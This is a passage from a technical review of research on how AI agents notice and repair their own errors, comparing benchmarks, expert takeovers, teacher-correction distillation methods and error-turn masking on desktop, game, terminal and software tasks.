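Some of the tasks may also have been impossible by the time the agent took over. By definition, a task is still solvable just before a root-cause error but not afterwards. In one case, EvoCUA-32B counted ten award categories as nine and then ordered nine trophies. An agent taking over could correct the number before the purchase, but perhaps not afterwards. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,250 states were recoverable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

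### Why noticing made so little difference

Agents passed 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed the error and 12.2% of those in which they did not. Both averages weight each agent equally. Agents often named the problem but did not correct the affected data, or fixed one consequence and missed the others.

The gap of 3.4 points probably understates the value of noticing an error. The judge read only the first three pieces of reasoning, so an agent that spotted the error on its tenth step counted as unaware. An agent could also succeed after some failures without noticing anything, because running out of steps was the root cause of 12.7% of failures and the takeover supplied up to 100 more steps.

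Agents also repair errors without remarking on them. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in uninterrupted desktop and web runs. The agents resolved 725 of these without help, and 172 of those cases had no identifiable point at which the agent recognised the error. For instance, an agent might keep switching between two product pages although it already knows which product fits the budget, and eventually choose the right one.

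The pass rates for single runs don't fit well with the completion rates in the table. One agent's single runs passed more than 31% of the time whether or not it noticed the error, yet no agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any depth, even with three tries. This may be because a program checked the single runs while a language model judged completion. The language model was strict, failing 5 of the 20 tasks that people passed in a sample of 80. Comparing runs where the agent noticed the error with runs where it didn't is therefore more useful than looking at the absolute rates.

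An earlier benchmark shows the step from noticing an error to repairing it more clearly. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,216 test cases from agents' failures on shorter desktop tasks. GPT 5.1 recognised the error 33.9% of the time when it worked alone, and 34.6% of the time when a small model, Jedi-7B, worked out where to click. Starting one step after the error, it completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with Jedi-7B. The pair would probably also do better on tasks without an error, so the gain isn't purely in recovery. Still, the results show that two agents can notice errors about equally often but differ greatly in how often they repair them.

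### Why repair can get harder as the evidence grows

EvoCUA-32B's awareness of errors rose from 24.7% at the root cause to 30.4% fifteen steps later, while its completion rate fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most errors five steps after the root cause, when it completed none of the tasks.

An error's effects accumulate. If an agent reads the wrong sales figure, copies it into a spreadsheet and emails a summary to a colleague, the wrong number is now in three places. An agent that takes over then has three chances to notice the error but also three things to correct, and it can't unsend the email.

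At 25 steps, the screenshot of the root cause is also no longer among the 20 the agent can see. The agent may notice that a total doesn't add up but be unable to see the page it misread, so it has to go back to the source and work out what happened. Between 20 and 25 steps, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, and its completion rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

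This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only four agents completed any tasks at 20 steps, and all four did worse at 25, but awareness rose in just two. Claude Opus 4.8 had 139 states across all six depths and GPT 5.5 had 69, so one or two tasks may account for changes of this size. The failures also differ between depths, because a case appears at 25 steps only if its error was still hidden by then.

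Comparing depths using only the failures that reach 25 steps would remove that last problem. On the shorter tasks, Bu and colleagues found that every agent they tested succeeded less often five steps after the error than one step after it, which supports the claim that delay makes repair harder.

### Training on verified recoveries

Hu and colleagues then tested whether an agent can learn to recover. They took failures on 377 other workflows and had the untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from each failed state with a hint. The first hint named the step that went wrong. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that contradicted that step, and a third identified the affected data. If all of these failed, a teacher model got one attempt.

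Hu and colleagues kept only the continuations that completed the task and removed the hint, so the model had to learn to notice the error without being told. This produced 8,577 training examples. The teacher made about 3,350 attempts in all, so Qwen generated at least three fifths of the examples.

They trained Qwen on these examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. The table shows the results on the untrained model's own failures, averaged over the six depths, and from a clean start on MyPCBench.

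| Training data | Noticed the error | Requirements met | Completed after an error | Completed from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries raised awareness of errors by 15.3 percentage points, about four times as much as training on successful runs did. This is good evidence that the model learned something specific to errors. The gain in the share of requirements met is weaker evidence, because about half of it also appeared in the control. An agent can also meet more requirements by doing well on the parts of the task that the error didn't affect.

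Full repair remained rare after training. When the model started immediately after the root cause, its completion rate rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it started 20 or 25 steps later, it completed no tasks either before or after training. Its awareness of errors did increase at both points, from 15.6% to 29.0% at 25 steps.

The largest practical gain came when agents began from a clean start, where training on recovery added 15.3 points and training on successful runs added 4.6. Hu and colleagues conclude that learning to recover also helps with ordinary tasks, which makes sense because agents make mistakes in those too. The training examples may also differ in difficulty, since successful runs come only from workflows that an agent completed, while the hints made it possible to collect solutions to workflows that the agents had failed.

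The trained model also continued other agents' failed attempts. Starting immediately after the error that caused the failure, it completed 16.6% of the tasks Kimi-K3 had failed, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself, although Kimi-K3 is much stronger when starting a task from the beginning. Any other agent has an advantage in this comparison because it includes only tasks that Kimi-K3 had failed. Running the untrained Qwen from the same states would show how much of the difference came from training.

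Hu and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Although many of the examples contain Qwen's own actions, they collected them once, from a fixed set of several agents' failures, and didn't update the states as Qwen learned. The experiment shows that supervised training can teach an agent to notice errors when the data contain both the error and its repair, but not whether on-policy RL would do the same or improve the late repairs, which stayed at zero after this training.

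### First errors in a driving game

Newer models recover better in a setting where errors show up quickly. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V as 150 tasks, including walking, driving, flying and shooting. The agent sees screenshots and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse, and the game pauses while the agent thinks.

Chen and colleagues recorded six models attempting each task once, for a total of 900 attempts. In 565 of these, they could identify and classify the first error that mattered to the task. They counted the model as recovered if, within ten decisions after that error, it either finished the task or made progress on two consecutive turns.

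| Model | Recovered from its first error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 65.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.6% |

In one case, Astra held the left key for 0.8 seconds and drove off the road. The next screenshot showed the car on the verge, so Astra could see the error without looking for more evidence, and it returned to its lane with shorter taps. Errors in reading the scene were harder to recover from, with a recovery rate of 19.6% across all six models, compared with about 36% after errors in steering or timing.

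The gap between the models remains when they make the same kind of error. When an input was too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction, Astra recovered 69.2% of the time, compared with 21–26% for the four weakest models. But Astra's errors may still have been milder within each category. Making progress on two turns is also much easier than completing the task.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 50 generated walking tasks. A failed attempt earned a reward of up to 0.3 for ending closer to the destination, so an agent that got free of a wall and walked on could score higher than one that stayed stuck, even if neither arrived. Success rose from 54.2% to 72.9% on separate walking tasks and from 15% to 23% on 100 tasks in the original game. When its path was blocked, the untrained model often repeated an action that didn't work, while the trained model tried something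 else. This change is consistent with better recovery, but Chen and colleagues don't report a recovery rate for the trained model.

### Errors that spread through a plan

In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) studied agents that call several tools at once. The agent's plan is a graph of which subtasks depend on which others, and the agent updates it after each round of results. The benchmark has 4,033 cases in which the error occurred in the latest round and 6,593 in which errors had spread or accumulated over several rounds. About a quarter of the cases come from real runs, and Guan and colleagues made the rest by inserting errors into correct runs.

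A language model scored how well each agent diagnosed the problem and revised the plan. Agents scored lower when the error had spread, particularly agents using small models. Averaged over all the criteria, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 42.0 to 36.9 out of 100, while GPT-5.2's fell from 60.2 to 59.2.

Every model scored higher on diagnosis than on replanning. On recent errors, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 for diagnosis and 41.2 for replanning. This resembles the gap between noticing and repair in desktop tasks, but the two scores use different criteria, so the same score may not be equally hard to reach on both. The replanning score also penalises wasted rounds. In one example, a tool returned nothing because a parameter had the wrong type. The agent blamed an earlier subtask and reran the whole workflow, taking 18 rounds for a task that needed six.

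Despite such detours, the models completed 89–95% of the tasks within 40 rounds. A language model simulates the tools' replies, so an agent can usually repeat a call without doing lasting damage. Repeating calls that send real payments or emails could do much more harm. The two models that Guan and colleagues examined in detail were worst at diagnosing unnecessary calls, probably because such calls succeed and produce no error message.

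### Why the recovery rates differ so widely

These studies report recovery rates from zero to 95%, mainly because they select errors differently and define recovery differently.

| Study | Errors tested | What counts as recovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When to Intervene?* | All errors found in the agent's own uninterrupted runs | The agent resolves that error | 52% |
| Chen and colleagues | The first error in the agent's own uninterrupted run | Completion or renewed progress within ten decisions | 22–66% |
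| Bu and colleagues | Errors inherited from failed runs, five steps later | Completing the task | 1–34% |
| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own failed runs, resumed after the error | Completing the task in any of three runs | 0–26% |
| Guan and colleagues | Mostly inserted errors | Completing the task within 40 rounds | 89–95% |

Selecting failed runs greatly lowers the measured recovery rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and repairs 52 of them as it works. The root causes in CUA-Recovery can come only from the other 48, because a root cause is by definition an error the agent never undid. If the agent repairs 10% of these when it resumes from them, its recovery rate is 10% in CUA-Recovery and 52% in the other study.

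An agent's ability to notice and repair an error also depends on who made it. An agent resuming its own run may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. An agent continuing another agent's run has a fresh view of the task, but also a history containing reasoning it wouldn't have written. Inserted errors may contradict the correct work around them, which makes them easier to find.

An experimenter could measure the effect of the design by giving one agent all three kinds of error in the same environment, matched for how much damage they do and how soon evidence of them appears. Without such a comparison, GPT-6-Astra's 65.7% in the game and GPT 5.5's 25.5% on the desktop don't show that the newer model is better at recovery.

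### What finished models cannot show about training

Even on a single benchmark, ranking finished models doesn't show why one recovers from errors better than another. GPT-6-Astra and Kimi-K3 differ in much more than whether or how they practised on their own mistakes. Astra might recover better because it reads screens more accurately, because its fine-tuning data included corrections, or because RL rewarded it for persisting.

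Separating them requires versions of one model from before and after a stage of training. Hu and colleagues make that comparison for supervised fine-tuning and Zhu and colleagues for RL, mostly with inserted errors on shorter tasks. Chen and colleagues have a model from before and after RL on a long visual task. Resuming both versions from the same points, where the untrained Qwen3.8-27B made its first errors, would show whether GRPO taught the model to get away from walls or only to avoid walking into them.

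## Teacher corrections on the agent's own trajectories

A stronger model can show an agent a repair that the agent would almost never find on its own. Hu and colleagues used a teacher this way only after hints had failed. Other methods have a teacher act, or comment on the agent's actions, throughout training.

*UOPD* (2026), a method for distilling multi-turn agents, notes that ordinary on-policy distillation makes poor actions less likely but does not directly supply better ones. A teacher that writes its own response from the state the agent has reached adds the correction directly to the training data.

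### A teacher's response at every turn

Li and colleagues trained two small students, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to fix software issues, with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder as the teacher. In each of five rounds, they collected rollouts on 512 tasks and trained the student on them.

In the DAgger-style version, the teacher and the student share the turns at random. In the AggreVaTe-style version, the student acts for up to 40 turns before the teacher takes over. In both versions, the student trains on the teacher's response at every turn.

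If the student edits the wrong file on turn 12, the rollout continues from that edit, and the teacher might respond on turn 13 by reverting it. The student then trains on reverting the edit, with its own mistake in the transcript. The target for turn 12 is also the teacher's response, so the student does not train on making the wrong edit.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved. Li and colleagues used 466 of the 500 issues because the software for the other 34 would not build.

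| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The models started from the same weights and used the same agent software, but their training data differed. GRPO used only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338, so its low score is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. SFT used the 684 teacher trajectories that passed their tests. The on-policy methods kept every rollout that submitted a valid patch, whether or not the patch worked, so they could use up to 2,560 trajectories.

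Li and colleagues also compared the methods on the 4B student with equal numbers of training samples. On a subset of 100 issues, DAgger-style training reached 26%, and SFT peaked at 20%. This suggests that the amount of data does not explain the whole gap, though a difference of six issues out of 100 could be due to chance.

On the 8B student, the DAgger-style version resolved about 17 more issues than distillation. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +9 percentage points. The lead is similar on the 4B student, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The lead over SFT is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

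Part of the advantage of DAgger-style training over distillation may have little to do with repairing mistakes. Early in training, a weak student's own rollouts often make little progress, so the teacher has little useful work to score. In DAgger-style training, the teacher's turns kept the early rollouts productive. With about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student resolved 20% of the 100 issues after DAgger-style training and 13% after distillation.

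### What the repetitive loops show

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause to each failure of the 4B models. After distillation, 44.3% of the runs that submitted no patch ended in a repetitive loop, compared with 22.7% after DAgger-style training. This looks like evidence that distillation leaves agents unable to escape loops.

However, the distilled model submitted a patch in 98.5% of its runs. Only about seven runs had no submission, so 44.3% of them is about three loops. DAgger-style training had about two loops in ten such runs. The untrained model submitted nothing on about 223 issues, and about 36 of those runs ended in loops. Distillation therefore removed most of these loops, along with most other failures to submit.

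The classification also has no category for an agent that looped and then submitted a bad patch, so it may miss some loops.

### Letting an expert finish the task

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler, four-step form of takeover on software issues.

1. The student starts the task, and the software picks a random turn between 0 and 30 for the handover.
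2. An expert model takes over with the student's transcript, reformatted to suit the expert, and finishes the task. Nothing tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The experimenters discard the trajectory if the final patch fails the tests or if the trajectory is too repetitive.
4. The student trains only on the turns that the expert wrote.

In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then finds it, writes a patch and tests it.

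*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two reasons for not using full DAgger. An expert that supplies one action at a time produces no finished patch to test. Querying the expert at every turn also means reprocessing the transcript each time, rather than once at a single handover. Unlike on-policy distillation, the paper's method does not need the expert's token probabilities, which most commercial models do not expose.

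The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified after different kinds of further training.

| Further training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
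| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The model trained on the mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 full trajectories also resolved 23 more of the 500 issues than the model trained on 2,000 full trajectories. The expert and the number of trajectories are nearly the same in both cases, and the takeovers contain fewer expert turns, so the expert's actions seem to be more useful as training data when they start from the student's own work.

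That could be because the expert demonstrates repairs, but a student's opening turns might not contain a mistake. As Lauffer points out, a student that approaches a problem differently also reaches states that the expert would not. Seeing the expert continue from sound but unfamiliar work could also help.

If repairs were the main benefit, later takeovers might teach more, since the student has had more time to go wrong. Lauffer and colleagues tested this by training separate models on equal numbers of early, middle and late takeovers. The models resolved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the issues, respectively. The rate rises with later takeovers, as expected, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight issues.

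### Successful trajectories that teach bad habits

Some tasks were easy enough that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still pass the tests, so passing did not guarantee that a trajectory was good training data. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any trajectory in which an agent took the same action three times in a row or issued 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.

The filter removed 8.5% of the successful trajectories for a 7-billion-parameter student and 3.6% for the 32B one. Removing these small shares had a large effect. The 32B model resolved 40.0% of the issues with the filter and 36.4% without it. On SWE-bench Lite, a different set of issues, the 7B model's resolution rate rose from 13.3% to 17% with the filter and fell to 11% without it.

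These experiments did not train on the student's turns, so the harm presumably came from loops that the expert continued or started. The expert for the 7B student was a 32B open-weight model, and models of this kind often fall into loops. An expert that takes over a repetitive transcript may continue the repetition, much as Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors.

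Training on the student's turns as well made no difference to the 7B model, but it left the 32B model at 31.8%, close to its starting score. Fine-tuning the 32B student entirely on its own successful rollouts made it worse. Supervised training raises the probability of every action it includes, so training on a rollout that succeeds despite a mistake also makes that mistake more likely.

### A teacher with hidden information

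Repairing someone else's mistake can be harder than doing the task from the beginning, even for a strong model. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) make correction easier by giving the teacher privileged information, which is available during training but hidden from the student. In ALFWorld, this includes which objects matter and where they are.

In LEAP, the student attempts a set of tasks. The teacher reads the failed attempts and rewrites the student's reasoning and actions at the turns that need correcting. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the correction is to take it out before going on. The student trains on all the corrections collected so far, then attempts tasks again.

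With GPT-4o as the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round. It fell to 83.6% after the second round and rose to 91.8% after the third. Without the hidden information, GPT-4o solved 65.7% of the tasks. The student also reached 91.8% when its teacher was its own starting version with access to the hidden information. In ALFWorld, the hidden information therefore mattered more than the teacher's general ability.

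Training the student to reproduce the corrections (SFT) worked much better than training it to prefer them to its own actions. After one round, success on unfamiliar tasks was 91.0% with SFT and at most 71.6% with DPO, a common preference method. Another preference method reached 88.1% when set up to behave more like SFT. This fits the earlier finding that suppressing a wrong action does not make the agent take the right one often.

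### When the student cannot imitate the teacher

The student also can't reliably imitate a teacher that acts on information hidden from the student. Suppose a mug is in one of four closed cupboards. The teacher knows which one and goes straight to it. The student sees four identical doors, so it can match the teacher's first choice only a quarter of the time, however long it trains.

Choudhury and Sodhi call this mismatch the realizability gap. It is the average distance between the teacher's action probabilities and those of the best policy that sees only the transcript. Their guarantee resembles DAgger's. Over H turns, the best student from the training rounds loses at most

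μH(ε + γ)

relative to the privileged teacher. Here μ is the recoverability coefficient, ε is the realizability gap, and γ is a training error that shrinks over the rounds. More training reduces γ but leaves ε unchanged. A better-informed teacher performs better but usually widens the gap, so extra information can make the student worse.

The experiment used five teachers whose prompts told them to use increasing amounts of the hidden information. After one round, students of the teacher told to use the least solved 73.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.0% for students of the middle teacher and 5.2% for students of the teacher told to use the most.

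One task was to find two kettles. The least-informed teacher wrongly recommended searching a cabinet. The middle teacher sent the student to the correct stove burner and explained that kettles are often found on stoves. The most-informed teacher chose the same burner but justified it by saying that the kettle was there. A student can learn where to look first from the middle teacher, but it probably learned from the most-informed teacher to state locations it had no way of knowing.

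The same problem would affect repairs of silent errors. Suppose an agent changes the wrong customer's phone plan and receives a success message. A privileged teacher can see the mistake and reverse it at once, but the transcript contains no cue for the student to do so. The student can instead learn a general habit, such as checking which customer's record has changed before it reports success. A useful correction would demonstrate that check first and then the repair.

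### When the teacher's signal fails

A teacher without privileged information can use only the student's transcript, and the student's mistakes may make that transcript unlike anything the teacher would have produced. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how unlikely the student's tokens were under the teacher. The tokens became less likely with each turn and were still unlikely after 200 training steps. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the KL divergence between student and teacher also grew over a trajectory. For two small students, the divergence also grew during training, and their success rates fell to nearly zero.

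Both groups conclude that the teacher becomes unreliable in these states. That is plausible, but disagreement alone does not prove it, because even a reliable teacher should assign low probability to the student's actions when the student keeps editing the wrong file. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence could come from either the student's failure to imitate or the teacher's uncertainty.

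Letting the teacher act is a more direct test. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, 62.3% of rollouts passed their tests when Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over from the 32B student, compared with about 36% when the student worked alone on tasks from the same collection. A strong expert could therefore often finish from the student's states. Claude had already solved the tasks it took over at least once, but Lauffer and colleagues do not report how often it would succeed from the beginning, so it is unclear how much starting from the student's work lowered its success rate.

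*TurnOPD* describes a different failure, in which the teacher's predictions match the student's too closely. On ALFWorld, the KL divergence between the two fell over the trajectory and was usually lower in failed rollouts than in successful ones. Failed agents tended to repeat themselves, and once a transcript contains several repetitions, both models assign a high probability to another. The loss is then smallest in the states where the student most needs correction.

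The paper models this by dividing each next-token distribution into two parts. A share λ goes to continuations that the transcript makes almost inevitable, and the models may disagree about the rest. The measured divergence is then at most

(1 − λ) × (the divergence on the rest).

If λ is 0.95 and the divergence on the rest is 2, the training signal is at most 0.1, and the student may have learned nothing about how to leave the loop.

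It is unclear why the divergence between student and teacher rises in some experiments and falls in others, since the experiments use different models and measures. Divergence could rise when the student wanders into varied, unfamiliar states and fall when it gets stuck. Either way, the size of the divergence is a poor guide to where a correction would help. A low average divergence, which Li and colleagues report for their DAgger-style model, is also weak evidence that a model behaves well after mistakes.

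### Four changes to distillation

The four methods in the table try to make the teacher's signal more useful. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects which of the student's turns to train on. The other three change the rollouts themselves or how much weight each turn gets in training.

| Method | What it changes | Success with ordinary distillation → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| TCOD | How many turns the student acts for | 60.5% → 79.2% (Qwen2.5-3B, unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms) |
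| Guided-OPD | Who acts on each turn | 16.1% → 19.9% (Qwen3-1.7B, average of three benchmarks) |
| SAGE-OPD | Which turns count | 61.9% → 70.2% (Qwen3-1.7B, unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms) |
| *TurnOPD* | Rollout length and the weight of each turn | 83.0% → 86.3% (Qwen3-1.7B, ALFWorld) |

These gains are not comparable because their baselines differ widely. After ordinary distillation, the same Qwen3-1.7B student solved 0.3% of ALFWorld tasks in the TCOD experiments, about 24% in the Guided-OPD experiments and 83% in the TurnOPD experiments. TurnOPD used a teacher specially trained on ALFWorld, which explains some of the range. But TCOD and Guided-OPD used nearly the same teacher with this student, so the collapse to 0.3% probably depends on details of the training setup. A method that prevents this collapse may add little when ordinary distillation already works. In the TurnOPD experiments, one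 version of TCOD reached 80.1% after the same number of training steps, below ordinary distillation's 83.0%, although it took less than half the time.

**TCOD** has two versions. The first stops the student after a few turns and gradually raises the limit, so the student gets little early practice with the later consequences of its mistakes. In the second, the teacher plays the opening of a successful trajectory and the student finishes it, with the teacher's share shrinking until the student does the whole task. According to learning-to-search theory, relying on this kind of roll-in is risky because the student starts from states that contain none of its own mistakes. Both versions avoid that problem only as the student takes over more of the trajectory.

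**Guided-OPD** mixes teacher and student turns within a rollout. The teacher takes every turn at first, and its share falls to zero over the first 80% of training. Training applies reverse KL to the student's turns to discourage outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability. It applies forward KL to the teacher's turns, so a teacher turn after a student mistake can introduce a repair the student would rarely sample.

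Keeping the teacher's share of turns fixed removed the benefit. As the share rose from 25% to 75%, average success fell from 16.1% to 14.8%, while a score that gives partial credit rose. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that students who always have help never learn to recover without it. Or they may get too little practice at finishing tasks by themselves. Li and colleagues' DAgger-style students did well even though the teacher still took 60% of the turns at the end, but those students also received the teacher's response on the turns they took themselves.

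**SAGE-OPD** has the teacher read each turn together with the environment's reply. The teacher marks the turn as acceptable (weight 0), doubtful (0.5) or clearly harmful (1). Obvious failures, such as an invalid command, get a weight of 1 automatically. Training then multiplies this weight by the teacher's average confidence in its most likely next token.

The confidence term reduces noise, but it can also reduce training in the confusing states that follow a mistake. In a loop, the teacher may instead be confident that the repetition will continue, so marking the turn as harmful gives more weight to a loss that may already be close to zero. The results are also mixed. The gain in the table is 11 tasks out of 134, and with a larger teacher, the same student did slightly worse than with ordinary distillation (73.9% against 74.9%).

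**TurnOPD** gradually moves towards giving every turn equal weight, because later turns otherwise contribute little to training. In one ALFWorld run, counting only the turns that enough rollouts reached, the last third received only about 4% of the loss. The change in weighting accounts for most of the method's gain in accuracy. TurnOPD also shortens most rollouts to save time, while trying to leave enough turns for at least 80% of successful attempts to finish. This could remove useful examples of recovery, since attempts in which the agent makes and repairs a mistake tend to take longer.

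None of these four methods checks whether the student can use a correction. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) adds this check by trying the teacher's action and then letting the current student finish the task. It strengthens the teacher's signal at that turn only if the outcome improves. Like any score based on the student's own rollouts, this one can undervalue a correction that the student cannot yet build on.

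### Better results without a measure of recovery

These experiments mostly report task success, and none starts the models from the same recorded mistakes before and after training, so the improvement could come from avoiding mistakes rather than recovering from them. LEAP's gains in ALFWorld came largely from more efficient searching, such as checking a desk for a phone before opening every drawer. The average number of actions fell from 18.6 to 11.3, as expected if the agent made fewer mistakes, though quicker recovery would also shorten its trajectories. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the teacher's corrections included when to turn back from an unsuitable product, but Choudhury and Sodhi did not measure that skill separately.

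Takeovers might teach an agent to escape loops. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of the 32B models. Before further training, loops accounted for 58.0% of the failures in which the model submitted nothing. The share was 53.7% for the best model trained on takeovers and 50.0% for the model trained on 3,000 full expert trajectories. These results provide no evidence that takeovers taught the agent to break out of loops better than ordinary imitation did, although the filter had deliberately removed many trajectories that contained loops.

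PivotOPD still provides the clearest evidence that a teacher's repairs improve recovery, because He and colleagues replayed the same 72 mistakes with each policy. The software experiments are a better test of whether corrections on the student's own trajectories help in realistic tasks, and the comparison between takeovers and an almost equal number of full expert trajectories suggests that they do.

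Takeovers could also help test recovery. If an expert finishes a task after the student has made a mistake, the state at the handover must have been recoverable. Hu and colleagues could not establish this for all their starting points. An experimenter could collect such states on tasks kept out of training, then start separate students trained with SFT, distillation or takeovers from each state and see whether they can finish the task.

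## Training that starts from failed states

An agent that trains only on ordinary attempts can practise recovering from a mistake only when it happens to make that mistake. If a particular mistake occurs in one attempt out of 50, a group of 16 attempts has a 72% chance of containing no example of it. Developers can instead save the environment and the transcript after a failure, then restore copies of both and train the agent from that point as often as they like. In learning-to-search terms, this reuses one roll-in for many roll-outs.

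Training from failed states involves three separate choices: whose mistake to save, who supplies the repair, and whether to update the agent with SFT or RL. Starting from a known failure ensures that there is something to repair, whereas in the takeovers that Lauffer and colleagues tested, the expert stepped in at a random turn, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Restoring a failed state can be difficult. Bang and colleagues replay the recorded actions, but the replay sometimes diverges from the original run because the interface responds at a different speed, so they allow up to three tries. A virtual machine snapshot avoids this problem by copying the whole running system.

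### Ten thousand repairs of failed terminal tasks

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair its own failures in a computer terminal. They built the training data in four steps.

1. The untrained model attempts each task several times in a virtual machine. The software takes a snapshot before running the hidden tests, so that the tests cannot alter the saved state, and keeps the snapshots of failed attempts.
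2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from each snapshot with the student's transcript. It knows that the attempt failed but not which tests failed. A detailed prompt has it inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure and decide what to keep.
3. Filters keep only the continuations that pass the tests, and discard any that break the task's rules or keep repeating a failed command.
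4. The student trains on the teacher's tokens alone, with its own failed attempt as context.

Xie and colleagues collected about 10,000 recoveries, in which a stronger teacher model solved tasks starting from failed states. Supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 of them raised the student's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, or five more of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They did not train another student on the same teacher's solutions from a clean start, so the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from practising repairs. Hu and colleagues ran a similar control on desktop tasks and found that training on recoveries helped more than training on successful runs.

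In training, the student also gets a short prompt saying that the previous attempt failed and that the environment has not been reset. It therefore practises repairing failures it has been told about, whereas Hu and colleagues removed such hints so that the agent had to detect the error itself. Terminal-Bench also gives the agent no warning when it has made a mistake.

### Keeping the mistake without learning to make it

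Ordinary SFT on a trajectory that contains a mistake and its repair raises the probability of both. Error-turn masking removes the mistake from the loss but leaves it in the transcript. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, write the loss as

L = −Σₜ mₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the agent's response on turn t, hₜ is the transcript before it, and mₜ is 0 if the response caused an error and 1 otherwise.

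Suppose an agent calls a function with a misspelt file name, reads the error message and calls the function again with the right name. The first call has m = 0, so training does not make it more likely. The second has m = 1, so the model learns to make the corrected call after the error. The first call and the error message stay in the transcript because without them the example would not show a recovery.

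Ouyang and colleagues tested this on agents that analyse satellite data by writing Python. They used 12 tasks for training and 176 for testing, and trained each model on one of three sets of 1,200 successful trajectories. The first set contains no errors, the second contains a teacher's errors and repairs, and the third is the second set with the error turns masked.

| Training data | Success, 4B model | Turns with an error, 4B | Success, 8B model | Turns with an error, 8B |
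|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With errors, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With errors, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Training on error-free trajectories made errors more frequent, as expected if a cloned agent struggles to recover from its first mistake. However, the error-free set was probably also less varied, because it followed manually checked solutions to only 12 tasks. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the mask. Masking added seven solved tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger one. These gains are small, but the share of turns with an error also fell by more than five points for both models.

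That share is not a recovery rate, because it falls if the agent makes fewer first mistakes or stops repeating a failed call. The mistakes in the training data were the teacher's, and the mask covers only errors that the software can detect, such as a crash or a broken rule. If the teacher picked the wrong satellite image without triggering an error and later corrected the choice, the student would still train on picking the wrong one.

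Masking error turns also helps coding agents. In *SWE-Mirror* (2025), masking worked better than deleting the turns for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over two percentage points from masking. Its software finds errors by searching for error messages, but ignores those that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests, because a failure there can be what the agent was looking for.

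Masking too much can discard useful examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT on entire reasoning attempts with wrong answers can still help. One language model judged 91% of the intermediate steps in such attempts to be sound, and another judged 82%. This is weaker evidence for agents, because wrong reasoning doesn't damage files as an agent's actions can.

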